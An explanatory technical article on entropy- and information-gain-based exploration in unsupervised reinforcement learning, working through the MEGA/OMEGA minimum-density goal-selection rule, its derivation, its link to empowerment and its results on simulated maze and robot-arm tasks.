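# Maximum-entropy and information-gain exploration in unsupervised reinforcement learning: what the idealised theory shows and how far it holds in deep RL

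## What does it mean to explore by maximising entropy or information gain?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, such as points in a game, and someone usually has to design it by hand for each new task. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, the agent first interacts with its environment without any task reward. The aim is for it to learn enough to master a task quickly when one is given later.

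In the first phase, the agent has no task to determine which actions are worth taking, so researchers usually give it an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience. Much of the theory concerns two such rewards. One encourages the agent to spread its experience over as many different situations as possible, which means maximising an entropy. The other encourages it to seek the observations that most reduce its uncertainty about how the environment works, which means maximising information gain.

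Mutti (2022), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning via State Entropy Maximization*, illustrates the setting with two children learning tennis. One has a lazy coach who leaves her to hit a ball against a wall for a week. When he then asks for a forehand, she manages a passable one after a few failed tries. The other child gets exact instructions from the first day and needs a week to reach the same point. Hitting the ball against the wall stands for unsupervised pre-training, and the lesson stands for fine-tuning. The story leaves open what the agent should carry over from pre-training to fine-tuning. According to Mutti, researchers have tried a model of the environment, a compact representation of its states, one or more policies, and a dataset of recorded experience.

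### States, policies and the replay buffer

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. Without the reward function, it is a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the tennis example, a state is one configuration of ball, racket, child and court.

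A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Once the agent follows a fixed policy, the environment's transition probabilities determine how much time it spends where. The state occupancy records this:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s | π)

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives early steps more weight. With γ = 0.99, step 100 counts a little over a third as much as step 0. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one.

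Most agents in this literature also keep a replay buffer, a record of everything they have experienced under all their past policies. An algorithm that can learn from such old data is called off-policy. The buffer mixes the occupancies of many policies, so it can be quite different from the occupancy of the current policy.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Three quantities from information theory recur throughout. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, use them to classify a large share of the intrinsic rewards in deep reinforcement learning, though they stress that an intrinsic reward need not be an information measure. The entropy of a probability distribution p measures how spread out it is:

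H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy, measured here in bits, is the average of −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the fraction of visits made to state x. Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C, and the buffer holds eight visits to A, one to B and one to C. The probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. If the agent then visits B and C three more times each, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy rises to 1.5 bits. The maximum for three states is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, reached only when the visits are spread evenly. Because entropy is the average of −log₂ p(x), a common intrinsic reward for visiting state x is −log₂ p(x) itself, which in the first buffer is 0.32 for A and 3.32 for B or C.

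The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence of p from q is zero when p and q agree, and infinite when p gives weight to an outcome that q rules out. In the example, the divergence of the buffer from the uniform distribution falls from 0.66 to 0.08 bits, and the entropy rises by the same amount. On a fixed, finite set of states, maximising entropy is therefore the same problem as minimising divergence from uniform. The order of the arguments matters. The divergence of the first buffer from uniform is 0.66 bits, but the divergence of uniform from the first buffer is 0.74.

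Mutual information says how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Take a lever with two positions, which an agent sets at random. If the position determines which of two doors opens, position and door share one bit. If the doors open at random whatever the agent does, they share none, even though the entropy of the door is one bit in both cases.

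### Four objectives with one vocabulary

"Maximum entropy" can mean at least three different things in reinforcement learning. Information gain, which is a difference of entropies, is a fourth related concept.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | When it is zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action entropy | the entropy of π(· \| s), averaged over the states it visits | the policy always takes the same action in the same state |
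| State entropy | H(d_π), the entropy of one policy's occupancy | the policy stays in a single state |
| Buffer entropy | the entropy of everything reached under all past policies | all past experience reached the same thing |
| Information gain | the expected fall in entropy of the agent's beliefs about the environment | no observation could change those beliefs |

Action entropy is the most familiar kind because of *Soft Actor-Critic*, a widely used algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) designed to succeed at a task "while acting as randomly as possible". Action entropy is a poor guide to where the agent ends up. If an agent faces ten doors in a row, each with two buttons, and the wrong button sends it back to the start, pressing buttons at random gives it the highest possible action entropy but gets it through all ten doors on only one attempt in 1,024. In *State Entropy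 Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) compared action entropy and state entropy as bonuses added to a task reward. Action entropy tends to scatter the agent's movements around a single dominant route, while state entropy can distribute them over several routes. When they placed an obstacle on the best route after training in a simulated manipulation task, the agent trained with state entropy often found its way round.

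Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) introduced state entropy as a goal in its own right in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. They asked what an agent could learn efficiently in an environment with no reward signal, and proposed a policy that visits states as evenly as possible. Their algorithm provably comes close to this policy, provided the agent can plan well for any given reward and estimate the distribution of states it visits.

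Buffer entropy comes from Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), who studied agents that must reach goals too distant to find by chance in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that because an off-policy agent can relabel any experience with any goal, the contents and size of the buffer matter, not the goals that produced it. They use the entropy of the achieved-goal distribution, which is the distribution of goals the agent has reached. A goal is usually a summary of the state, such as a simulated ant's position in a maze without the angles of its legs. Their entropy-gain rule selects each new goal by how much attempting it should raise this entropy.

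Buffer entropy and state entropy can differ widely. If an agent runs three policies in turn, staying in state A under the first, B under the second and C under the third, the buffer is perfectly even, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, but each policy has a state entropy of zero. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025) object in *SEMDICE* that popular methods for maximising state entropy confuse the two. These methods estimate how rare a state is from the replay buffer and use that estimate to improve the current policy, so it is unclear whether they ever reach a policy with maximal state entropy. The objection applies if pre-training is meant to produce a single policy. If it is meant to produce a dataset, buffer entropy is the right measure, and what Lee and colleagues treat as a bias is close to the target that Pitis and colleagues set out to reach.

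Information gain is the expected reduction in Shannon entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) traces this formula to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. Deep-learning versions often train several models of the environment and use their disagreement to estimate what remains to be learned. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classifies information gain under curiosity and state coverage under entropy.

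Calculating information gain requires a prior belief over possible environments. Suppose the agent has one bit of uncertainty because it thinks a lever is equally likely to always open the left door or to open either door at random. With probability 3/4 the first pull opens the left door, and the odds shift to two to one for "always left". With probability 1/4 it opens the right door, and the agent knows the lever is random. The expected gain is 0.31 bits. A second pull adds 0.24 bits on average, and the total expected gain can never exceed the initial one bit of uncertainty. Once the agent knows that the lever is random, pulling it again gives no information, although the doors remain as unpredictable as before. An agent rewarded for surprise would keep pulling. Researchers call such a source of endless but uninformative randomness a noisy TV.

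Some authors use "information gain" to mean something else. *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, by Still and Precup, describes exploration as behaviour that optimises information gain, but it maximises predictive information, the mutual information between the present state and action and the next state. An agent that fully understands a working lever still collects predictive information with every pull, but its information gain is zero because it has no beliefs left to revise.

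### What the idealised theory takes for granted

An agent can explore badly because its intrinsic reward is highest for the wrong experience, or because its learning algorithm never finds the behaviour that earns the reward. Viteri and colleagues study exactly optimal policies to separate these two causes, and most of the theory similarly removes the learning difficulties to see what the objective alone would produce. Five simplifications remove much of the difficulty.

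One assumption is that the agent achieves whatever goal it pursues. Pitis and colleagues make this assumption because they need to know which goals an attempt is likely to achieve, and they do not know that distribution. It is hard to learn because by the time the agent has enough data to predict what happens when it aims at a rare goal, the goal is no longer rare. The assumption reduces their rule to pursuing the rarest previously achieved goal in the buffer.

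Deterministic dynamics, where each action in each state always leads to the same next state, is a separate assumption, because a skilled policy can often reach its goal in a noisy environment and a poor one can miss it even in a deterministic one. When the dynamics are deterministic, a single recorded transition shows everything there is to know about taking that action in that state. The practical algorithm of Lee and colleagues replaces an average over possible next states with the one next state in the data. In general this gives only an upper bound on the function they want to minimise, but the bound is exact in a deterministic environment.

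Theorists often make a third simplification when they analyse exploration methods that train a contrastive critic, a network that tells true pairs of present and future states from random pairs. With perfect training, the critic's output is the logarithm of how much more likely a future state is after the present state and action than it is overall. They assume a fully expressive representation, meaning that the critic equals this log ratio exactly, so they can analyse the probabilities without modelling the network.

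The usual definition of state entropy also averages over infinitely many runs. A policy might flip a coin at the start, go left or right accordingly, and stay there. Averaged over runs, it spends equal time in two states, which gives an entropy of one bit, but the entropy within any single run is zero. Theorists accept this because the averaged problem is tractable. Hazan and colleagues show that, when the environment is known, the problem becomes a convex optimisation over occupancies, and that a policy that looks only at the current state can solve it. Mutti shows that with a finite number of runs the problem is inherently harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that a policy may need to remember what it has already done.

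The theory mostly assumes that the agent sees the full state, but many practical agents do not. Keller and colleagues point out that a robot watching itself through a third-person camera has to infer its body position and movement from the image. Entropy over images differs from entropy over states because two rooms that look alike count as one image, while a flickering screen counts as many. Assuming full observation avoids this problem and keeps the Markov property, which means the current state is all a policy needs for predicting what comes next.

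Papers often combine several of these assumptions. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that optimises directly over states and actions, has a perfect critic, and looks one deterministic step ahead. They write, "In practice, these assumptions are very unrealistic", but justify them by citing earlier work by Pitis and colleagues that used similar simplifications "to give a conceptual picture of exploration methods". In their experiments, however, the agents learn the critic from data and sample futures many steps ahead, and one grid world contains a region of pure noise.

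## How does choosing goals by entropy gain work?

In one of Pitis and colleagues' long-distance tasks, an agent must move a point from the bottom left corner of a maze to the top right, and it gets no useful feedback until the point arrives. The chance of arriving by random movement shrinks exponentially with the distance, so the agent could practise for a very long time without learning anything about the far corner. Pitis and colleagues therefore let the agent choose nearer goals for itself, using a rule they derived from an entropy objective.

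### From matching a distribution to maximising entropy

The derivation compares two distributions. The desired-goal distribution p_dg covers the goals the agent will have to reach in the end, and the achieved-goal distribution p_ag covers the goals recorded in its replay buffer. Every successful route to a goal passes through that goal, so Pitis and colleagues assume that the more often the agent has achieved a goal, the more useful data it has for learning to reach it. They concede that they have no precise account of which data is useful. They also assume that the desired goals are uniformly distributed and that the agent always starts in roughly the same place. The agent should then make its achieved goals resemble the desired ones, which means minimising

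J_original = D_KL(p_dg ‖ p_ag) = Σ_g p_dg(g) log [p_dg(g) / p_ag(g)]

With the arguments in this order, the divergence penalises a buffer for lacking desired goals. The reversed divergence would penalise it for containing any other goals, and would stay infinite whenever the start lies outside the desired set, because the buffer always contains goals near the start. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019), from which Pitis and colleagues took the distribution-matching idea, uses the reversed order but avoids this problem because its target is usually uniform over all states.

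Even with the two distributions in the right order, the objective fails at the start of training. Suppose an agent has 100 past goals in its buffer, 70 of them A, 25 B and 5 C, and the only desired goal is D, which it has never reached. Then p_ag(D) is zero and the divergence is infinite. Achieving A, B or C once more leaves the divergence infinite, so the objective does not favour any of the three.

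Pitis and colleagues replace this objective with one that is always finite on a finite set of goals, which they call Maximum Entropy Goal Achievement, or MEGA:

J_MEGA = −H[p_ag]

They argue that the agent usually does not know in which direction D lies, and that a guess based on straight-line distance can lead it into a dead end, so it should expand in all directions at once, much as a breadth-first search does. This step is a heuristic and does not follow from the original objective, because an agent could reach the highest entropy possible on A, B and C by visiting them equally often and never find D. In practice, the agent finds new goals by taking random actions around the goals it already knows.

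If nobody has specified any desired goals, the method stops here. Otherwise the agent has to return to the original objective once that becomes finite. OMEGA, the extended version, does this by matching a mixture of the desired goals and a uniform distribution over everything achieved so far:

J_OMEGA = D_KL(p_α ‖ p_ag), where p_α = α p_dg + (1 − α) Uniform(support of p_ag)

α = 1 / max(b + D_KL(p_dg ‖ p_ag), 1)

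In practice, the agent pursues a desired goal with probability α and otherwise follows the MEGA rule. Pitis and colleagues set b to −3. In the example, α is 0 until the agent first reaches D. The divergence is then log 101, about 4.6, and α jumps to 0.62. Once D makes up about 1.8% of the buffer, the divergence falls to 4 and α reaches 1. With b = 1, α would reach 1 only if the two distributions matched exactly, which never happens because the buffer always holds too many goals from near the start.

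### What one more achieved goal adds

To optimise the MEGA objective, the agent has to predict how an attempt will change the buffer. Let q(g′ | ĝ) be the probability that it achieves g′ when it aims at ĝ, let the buffer hold |B| achieved goals, and let η = 1/|B|. Writing p for p_ag, and supposing that each attempt adds exactly one achieved goal g′ to the buffer, the share of each goal g becomes

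p_new(g) = (p(g) + η · 1[g = g′]) / (1 + η)

where 1[g = g′] is 1 for the goal just achieved and 0 for all others. The division by 1 + η is the same whatever the agent achieves, so it cannot affect which outcome is best. Apart from that division, only the term for g′ changes. Proposition 1 of Pitis and colleagues states that the best goal ĝ is the one with the highest expected value, under q(g′ | ĝ), of the pointwise gain

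ΔH(g′) = p(g′) log p(g′) − (p(g′) + η) log(p(g′) + η)

This saves computation, because the agent no longer has to sum over the whole goal set for every possible outcome of every possible attempt. But ΔH is not quite the change in entropy, since the proof drops the constants that come from dividing by 1 + η. If they are kept, the new entropy is

H[p_new] = (H[p] + ΔH(g′)) / (1 + η) + log(1 + η)

This increases whenever ΔH does, so the ranking of goals doesn't change. For the buffer of 70, 25 and 5, the entropy is 0.746 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits), and η is 0.01. The last column is used in the next step of the derivation.

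| Next goal achieved | Current share | Pointwise gain ΔH | True change in entropy | η(−1 − log p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | −0.0065 | −0.0039 | −0.0064 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.0037 | +0.0062 | +0.0039 |
| C | 0.05 | +0.0190 | +0.0214 | +0.0200 |

If the agent can reach all three goals reliably, it should aim at C.

Assuming one new goal per attempt is a simplification, because the buffer records the goal achieved at every step. If the path to C runs through A, a successful attempt at C also adds visits to A, which the formula leaves out.

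### The limit of a large buffer

Proposition 2 describes what happens as the buffer grows and η shrinks towards zero. Dividing the pointwise gain by η and rearranging gives

ΔH(g′)/η = −log [(1 + η/p)^(p/η)] − log(p + η)

The expression inside the square brackets tends to e, so the whole expression tends to −1 − log p(g′). This is the gradient of the entropy, the rate at which entropy changes as the share of g′ increases. In the table, the approximation is close for A and B and about 5% too high for C. It is accurate only when η/p, the size of one visit relative to the visits already recorded, is small, and for C this ratio is still one fifth.

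Averaging the gradient over the possible outcomes of an attempt, and leaving out terms that are the same for every goal, gives the objective

ĝ* = argmax over ĝ of D_KL(q ‖ p) + H[q]

where q stands for q(· | ĝ). Pitis and colleagues interpret the two terms as a preference for outcomes that differ as much as possible from past experience and also from one another. The formula seems to reward an attempt for having varied outcomes. Written out, however, the two terms are

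D_KL(q ‖ p) + H[q] = (Σ q log q − Σ q log p) − Σ q log q = −Σ q log p

The entropy of the outcomes cancels, leaving the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the outcomes of the attempt. The cross-entropy is linear in q, so an attempt that ends in B or C with equal probability scores halfway between a sure B and a sure C. In the example, the sure C scores 3.00 and the even mixture scores 2.19, although the mixture has an entropy of 0.69 and the sure C has none. A single greedy step therefore always favours the rarest outcome the agent can reliably reach.

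The limiting formula also gives an infinite score to any attempt that might reach a goal the agent has never achieved, because −log p(g′) is infinite when p(g′) is zero. Suppose one attempt in a hundred at A ends in the unseen goal D. The limiting formula then ranks A above C. The exact gain for reaching D is −η log η, or 0.046 nats with 100 past goals, and a 1% chance of it raises the value of attempting A only to −0.0060. If the shares of the other goals stayed the same, the buffer would need more than 10¹¹⁴ entries before the exact rule also ranked A above C. Pitis and colleagues avoid the infinity by smoothing the record of achieved goals into a density that is positive everywhere, which they justify by treating the observed goals as noisy.

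### The minimum-density rule

The agent still needs q, which it does not know. Proposition 3 assumes that q(g′ | ĝ) = 1[g′ = ĝ], meaning that the agent always achieves the goal it aims at. The entropy of the outcome is then zero, the divergence is −log p(ĝ), and the objective becomes

ĝ* = argmin over ĝ of p_ag(ĝ)

The agent should pursue the past goal that is rarest in its buffer.

If the agent always reaches the goal it chooses, the minimum-density rule in Proposition 3 is exact for a buffer of any size, even though the proposition follows from Proposition 2, which assumes a large buffer. The slope of the pointwise gain with respect to p is log[p/(p + η)], which is negative for every buffer size, so the rarest goal has the highest exact gain. The large-buffer limit affects the choice only when an attempt can end somewhere other than the chosen goal, so whether goals are achievable matters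 much more than whether η is small.

The practical algorithm fits a density model to the achieved goals, samples 100 candidate goals from the buffer, discards those that are out of reach according to the agent's value estimates, and pursues the one with the lowest density. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it acts more randomly, so it explores the surrounding area instead of staying there.

Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) apply the same derivation in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, where a four-legged robot trains without rewards so that it can later follow any reward function it is given. They too start from a matching objective that is infinite or unknowable, replace it with the entropy of achieved behaviours, and note that they do not know what a chosen behaviour will lead to. They then sample behaviours with a probability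 that rises as density falls, instead of always choosing the one with the lowest density, as Pitis and colleagues do.

### What changes when attempts miss

Suppose the agent reaches A and B whenever it tries, but reaches C in only 20% of attempts and ends in A in the other 80%. The expected gain from aiming at C is then

0.2 × 0.0190 + 0.8 × (−0.0065) = −0.0014

Aiming at B gives +0.0037, so B is the better choice, but the minimum-density rule still selects C. The dropped constants shift the zero point, so the true entropy would rise by 0.0012 nats after an average attempt at C. B still ranks higher, with a true rise of 0.0062 nats. C would become the better choice only if the agent succeeded in about 40% of its attempts.

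The 40% figure depends on using entropy to measure coverage. OMEGA approximates the entropy objective by the divergence of the buffer from a uniform distribution. The two objectives have the same optimum if the agent can reach every goal equally often, but away from it they value rare goals differently. In the limit of a large buffer, a visit to a goal is worth −log p under the entropy objective but is proportional to 1/p under the uniform objective, which grows much faster as p falls. Hazan and colleagues had already noted that matching a uniform target in this way may push an agent towards even coverage more aggressively than entropy does. In the example, the uniform objective reverses the decision, making C the better choice once the agent succeeds in 15% of its attempts.

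Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, argue that goal selection should always combine rarity with reachability. In their example, two rooms have no door between them, and the agent starts most episodes in the first, so tiles in the second are rarer in the buffer. A rule based on rarity alone therefore selects a tile in the second room even when the agent is in the first and cannot reach it. Selecting goals only from past experience does not prevent this, because the agent has been in the second room before. Their score multiplies the estimated discounted chance of reaching a goal by the inverse of the number of visits to it. This is exactly the value of a reward of 1/n for reaching a goal visited n times, and it is zero for any goal that is out of reach.

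| Rule | Score for B, always reached | Score for C, reached 20% of the time | C beats B when success exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum density | share 0.25 | share 0.05, selected | any rate |
| Entropy gain | 0.0037 | −0.0014 | 40% |
| Match to uniform | 0.039 | 0.048 | 15% |
| Reachability × 1/visits | 0.040 | 0.040 | 20% |

The last row leaves out the discount for slow arrival, which would break the tie in favour of the closer goal. The product rule also gives every failed attempt a value of zero, whether it ends in a heavily visited place or a new one, whereas entropy gain penalises the attempt at C because failures add more visits to A.

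### Why repetition produces the diversity

Each step favours the rarest outcome the agent can reliably reach, so the buffer evens out only over many steps. If the agent reaches every goal it tries, the first twenty attempts in the example all go to C, which brings B and C to 25 visits each. The agent then alternates between them. After 110 attempts in total, A, B and C have 70 visits each, and the entropy has risen from 0.746 to 1.099 nats, the maximum for three goals. If the agent misses C 80% of the time, the entropy-gain rule instead picks B for the first seventeen attempts before C becomes worth trying.

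Pitis and colleagues point out that this procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for optimising a smooth curved function over a convex set. At each step, the algorithm replaces the function by a flat approximation at the current point, finds the point of the set that is best under this approximation, and moves a little way towards it. Here the current point is the distribution in the buffer, and the flat approximation is the linear score −Σ q log p. The best available point is the outcome distribution of the chosen goal. The agent takes the step when it adds the result to the buffer, which on average gives

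p_new = p + (q − p) / (|B| + 1)

With 100 past goals the step covers 1/101 of the distance, and the steps get shorter as the buffer fills.

Hazan and colleagues use the same scheme for whole policies. They take the gradient of the entropy at the current state distribution, use it as a reward, find the best policy for that reward with a planner, and add this policy to a mixture with a small weight. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) separates the work into density estimation, which supplies the gradient, and policy search, which solves the linear problem. MEGA uses its density model for the first step. For the second, it searches only among about a hundred past goals, which takes far less computation than planning from scratch but can only find what the agent's current goal-reaching policy can do.

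The gradient of entropy, −1 − log p, becomes unbounded as p approaches zero, so the usual step-by-step guarantee for Frank–Wolfe does not apply to plain entropy. Hazan and colleagues therefore optimise a smoothed entropy, with a small constant added inside the logarithm. In *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025) look for a mixture of policies that spreads its visits evenly over rewarding states. They measure diversity by −½ Σ p² instead of entropy, partly because this function has bounded curvature.

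Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues found the same reliance on repetition in methods that reward novelty or prediction error. Each round of such a method is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has a deterministic solution, so the latest policy may not explore widely even if the policies from all rounds together do. They therefore return the historical average of the policies, which the agent follows by picking one past policy at random at the start of each episode and using it throughout. A replay buffer averages over past policies in a similar way, but it provides a dataset rather than a policy.

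### The link to empowerment

Pitis and colleagues also connect their objective to empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines empowerment as the largest mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state in which it ends, over all ways of choosing the sequence. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that, because of this maximisation, empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not on the policy the agent follows.

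For an agent that sets itself goals, the inputs are goals instead of actions. Its empowerment is

E = max over p_g of I(G; G′), where I(G; G′) = H(G′) − H(G′ | G)

Here G is the goal the agent aims at, drawn from p_g, and G′ is the goal it achieves. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains, for the version with actions, that the measure combines the variety of achievable outcomes with control over them. H(G′) is large when the agent achieves many different goals, and H(G′ | G) is small when the goal it aims at determines the one it achieves.

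The obvious way to raise this quantity is on-policy, meaning that the agent trains on the distribution of goals for which the mutual information should be high. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) expresses the quantity as H(G) − H(G | S), where S is the state reached. It maximises H(G) by setting goals that are as diverse as possible, and minimises H(G | S) by learning to reach them. At full strength, it would make the agent aim at A, B and C equally often. If every attempt succeeded, 110 attempts would bring the entropy of the example buffer to 1.02 nats, compared with 1.10 under the minimum-density rule, because a third of them would aim at A, which the buffer already holds in excess.

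Pitis and colleagues argue that an off-policy agent need not practise on the goals it will later be judged on. Because it can relabel its experience, its practice goals only need to produce useful data. In their method, the choice of goals raises the entropy of the buffer, a proxy for H(G′), and the learning algorithm reduces H(G′ | G) by getting better at reaching goals. They say the result only approximates empowerment. The buffer reflects all past policies rather than the current one, and the distribution of practice goals that maximises its entropy need not maximise the mutual information.

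The gap between the two can be large when the agent misses its goals. The agent in the earlier example reaches A and B whenever it tries, but reaches C only 20% of the time and otherwise lands in A. If it does not improve, three ways of dividing its attempts give the following long-run results.

| Long-run aim | Attempts at A, B, C | Entropy of outcomes (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
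| Equal attempts | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Highest mutual information | 32%, 48%, 20% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Highest outcome entropy | 0%, 38%, 62% | 0.97 | 0.66 |

An agent that maximises the entropy of outcomes aims for C in 62% of its attempts, because its failures supply all the visits to A that an even buffer needs. An agent that maximises mutual information aims for C in only 20% of attempts, because it has little control over where it ends up when it does. Of the three agents, the one that collects the most varied data therefore has the least control over its outcomes, at least while its skill stays the same.

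Pitis and colleagues expect the agent's skill to improve. If practice raises the success rate at C to 100%, all three rows become the same, with equal attempts and a mutual information of 1.10 nats, and an agent that has tried C three times as often should get there sooner. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) give some support for the link between skill and empowerment in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*. They prove that when goals are drawn uniformly from a finite set of states, the average success rate sets upper and lower bounds on the mutual information between goals and outcomes, and both bounds rise with success. The equal-attempts agent succeeds 73% of the time on average, so its mutual information must lie between 0.33 and 0.73 nats. The actual value is 0.69.

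If C is hard to reach because the environment is random, for example because the floor in front of it is slippery, practice will not raise the 20%. An agent that maximises outcome entropy will still aim most of its attempts at C, which it cannot reach reliably, and the growing variety of outcomes in its buffer will overstate what it can do on demand.

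## Does the minimum-density rule survive contact with neural networks?

The minimum-density rule is exact when the agent always reaches the goal it chooses and knows how often it has reached each goal. An agent that learns with neural networks meets neither condition. Early in training it misses most of the distant goals, and its goals are continuous coordinates that almost never repeat exactly. Pitis and colleagues therefore added several mechanisms to the rule and tested the combination on four simulated tasks that a standard agent fails to learn.

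| Task | What the agent must do | Numbers in a goal | Steps per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointMaze | Move a point across a 10 × 10 maze whose walls it cannot see | 2 | 50 |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged "ant" along a U-shaped corridor | 2 | 500 |
| FetchPickAndPlace (hard) | Grasp a box with a robot arm and hold it 20 to 45 cm in the air | 3 | 50 |
| FetchStack2 | Move two blocks and leave one on top of the other | 6 | 50 |

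The standard agent combines DDPG with hindsight experience replay (HER). DDPG is an off-policy algorithm that trains a critic network to estimate how good each action is for reaching a given goal, and a policy network to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. HER lets the agent learn from failed attempts by also treating a place it did reach as the goal. This works well for goals near the start. But when Pitis and colleagues raised the height to which the arm had to lift the box, the HER agent could no longer learn the task in reasonable time, while OMEGA learned it at every height.

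### What the working algorithm adds

The rule requires the density of past goals, and exact counts are useless when no two goals coincide. Pitis and colleagues use a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each recorded goal and adds up the curves. This smoothing keeps all scores finite. They refit the estimate at every optimisation step on 10,000 goals sampled from the buffer.

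Pitis and colleagues also tried two neural alternatives on PointMaze, with three seeds (independent runs with different random numbers) for each. A normalising flow, which learns an invertible map from the data to a simple distribution and so provides true densities, did about as well as the kernel estimate. Random network distillation made very slow progress. It trains one network to match the output of another with fixed random weights, and uses the error to measure how unfamiliar an input is. The minimum-density rule needs only a ranking of goals, so this error could in principle replace a true density, but in this test it evidently ranked the goals badly. Pitis and colleagues report a parameter search only for the kernel estimate, and they expect random network distillation to do better in high dimensions.

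The agent compares only 100 sampled candidates, so on average about 1% of its past goals lie in sparser regions than the goal it pursues. Because the candidates come from the buffer, the agent has reached each of them at least once, which partly supports the assumption that it will reach its chosen goal again.

The agent also rejects candidate goals when the critic's value for them falls below a threshold. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal, so the value is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The threshold starts at −3, which admits only goals a few steps away. It drops by 1 whenever the agent has reached its chosen goal in more than 70% of the last ten episodes, and rises by 1 whenever it has succeeded in fewer than 30%. Pitis and colleagues found that the cutoff usually made no difference, though it slightly slowed learning on PointMaze and sometimes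 stopped the agent from diverging on FetchStack2. It helped considerably when they added the task's own distant goal to the candidates, which suggests that sampling from the buffer normally does most to keep goals within reach.

To find new goals, the agent acts at random 10% of the time, and this share rises by ten percentage points each time it reaches its chosen goal within an episode. In AntMaze, the agent walks almost straight to the goal and then wanders around it. The extra randomness improved results substantially on PointMaze, and some runs on FetchStack2 succeeded only because of it. The derivation of the rule does not cover this random exploration, although all growth of the explored region depends on it.

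Finally, people chose what counts as a goal. Leaving out details such as the angles of the ant's legs keeps the goal space to six dimensions or fewer and protects the agent from a noisy TV, since a flickering screen does not change the ant's position. Pitis and colleagues suspect that these meaningful goal spaces are a major reason for MEGA's success.

The choice also matters mathematically, because the density of a continuous variable depends on its coordinates. Suppose an agent has spread its visits evenly along a corridor of length 1. Measured by position x, every place has the same density, so the rule favours none. If the goal is expressed as x² instead, the same visits have a density of 5 at x = 0.1 and only 0.5 at the far end, so the rule keeps sending the agent to the far end. Pitis and colleagues foresaw this problem for learned goal spaces, but did not run into it with theirs.

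### How it compared with other ways of choosing goals

Pitis and colleagues ran five other selection rules in the same code:

- HER always pursues the task's own goal.
- Achieved picks a past goal at random.
- Diverse picks past goals with probability inversely proportional to their density, which makes the choice roughly uniform over everything achieved so far.
- GoalDisc trains a predictor of success and picks the goal closest to a 50% chance.
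- MinQ picks the goal that the critic considers hardest.

On PointMaze, MEGA and OMEGA reached the target corner after about 2,000 attempts, or 100,000 steps. None of the other rules had meaningful success in 1 million steps. On AntMaze, GoalDisc was about as good as MEGA, and the remaining rules failed. HER solved none of the four tasks. MEGA and OMEGA solved FetchStack2 without human demonstrations or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks, which earlier work had needed.

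Pitis and colleagues used a kernel estimate to measure the entropy of the buffer in the two mazes. It grew much faster under MEGA and OMEGA than under most of the other rules, and the agents began to succeed at the task as it approached its maximum. OMEGA's entropy then fell because the agent turned to the task's own goals and filled the buffer with them. GoalDisc also raised the entropy well on AntMaze, which has only one corridor. In PointMaze, which has dead ends, GoalDisc and MinQ went deep in a few directions and ignored nearer goals that would have opened new paths. Diverse covered the known area evenly but expanded it slowly, because most of its goals lay in the interior.

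Pitis and colleagues also tested an earlier method that replays rare experience more often during training without changing the agent's goals. With this method, HER had some success with the box and none on PointMaze. Emphasising rare data helps a network generalise, but it does not get the agent across a long gap that its data does not cover.

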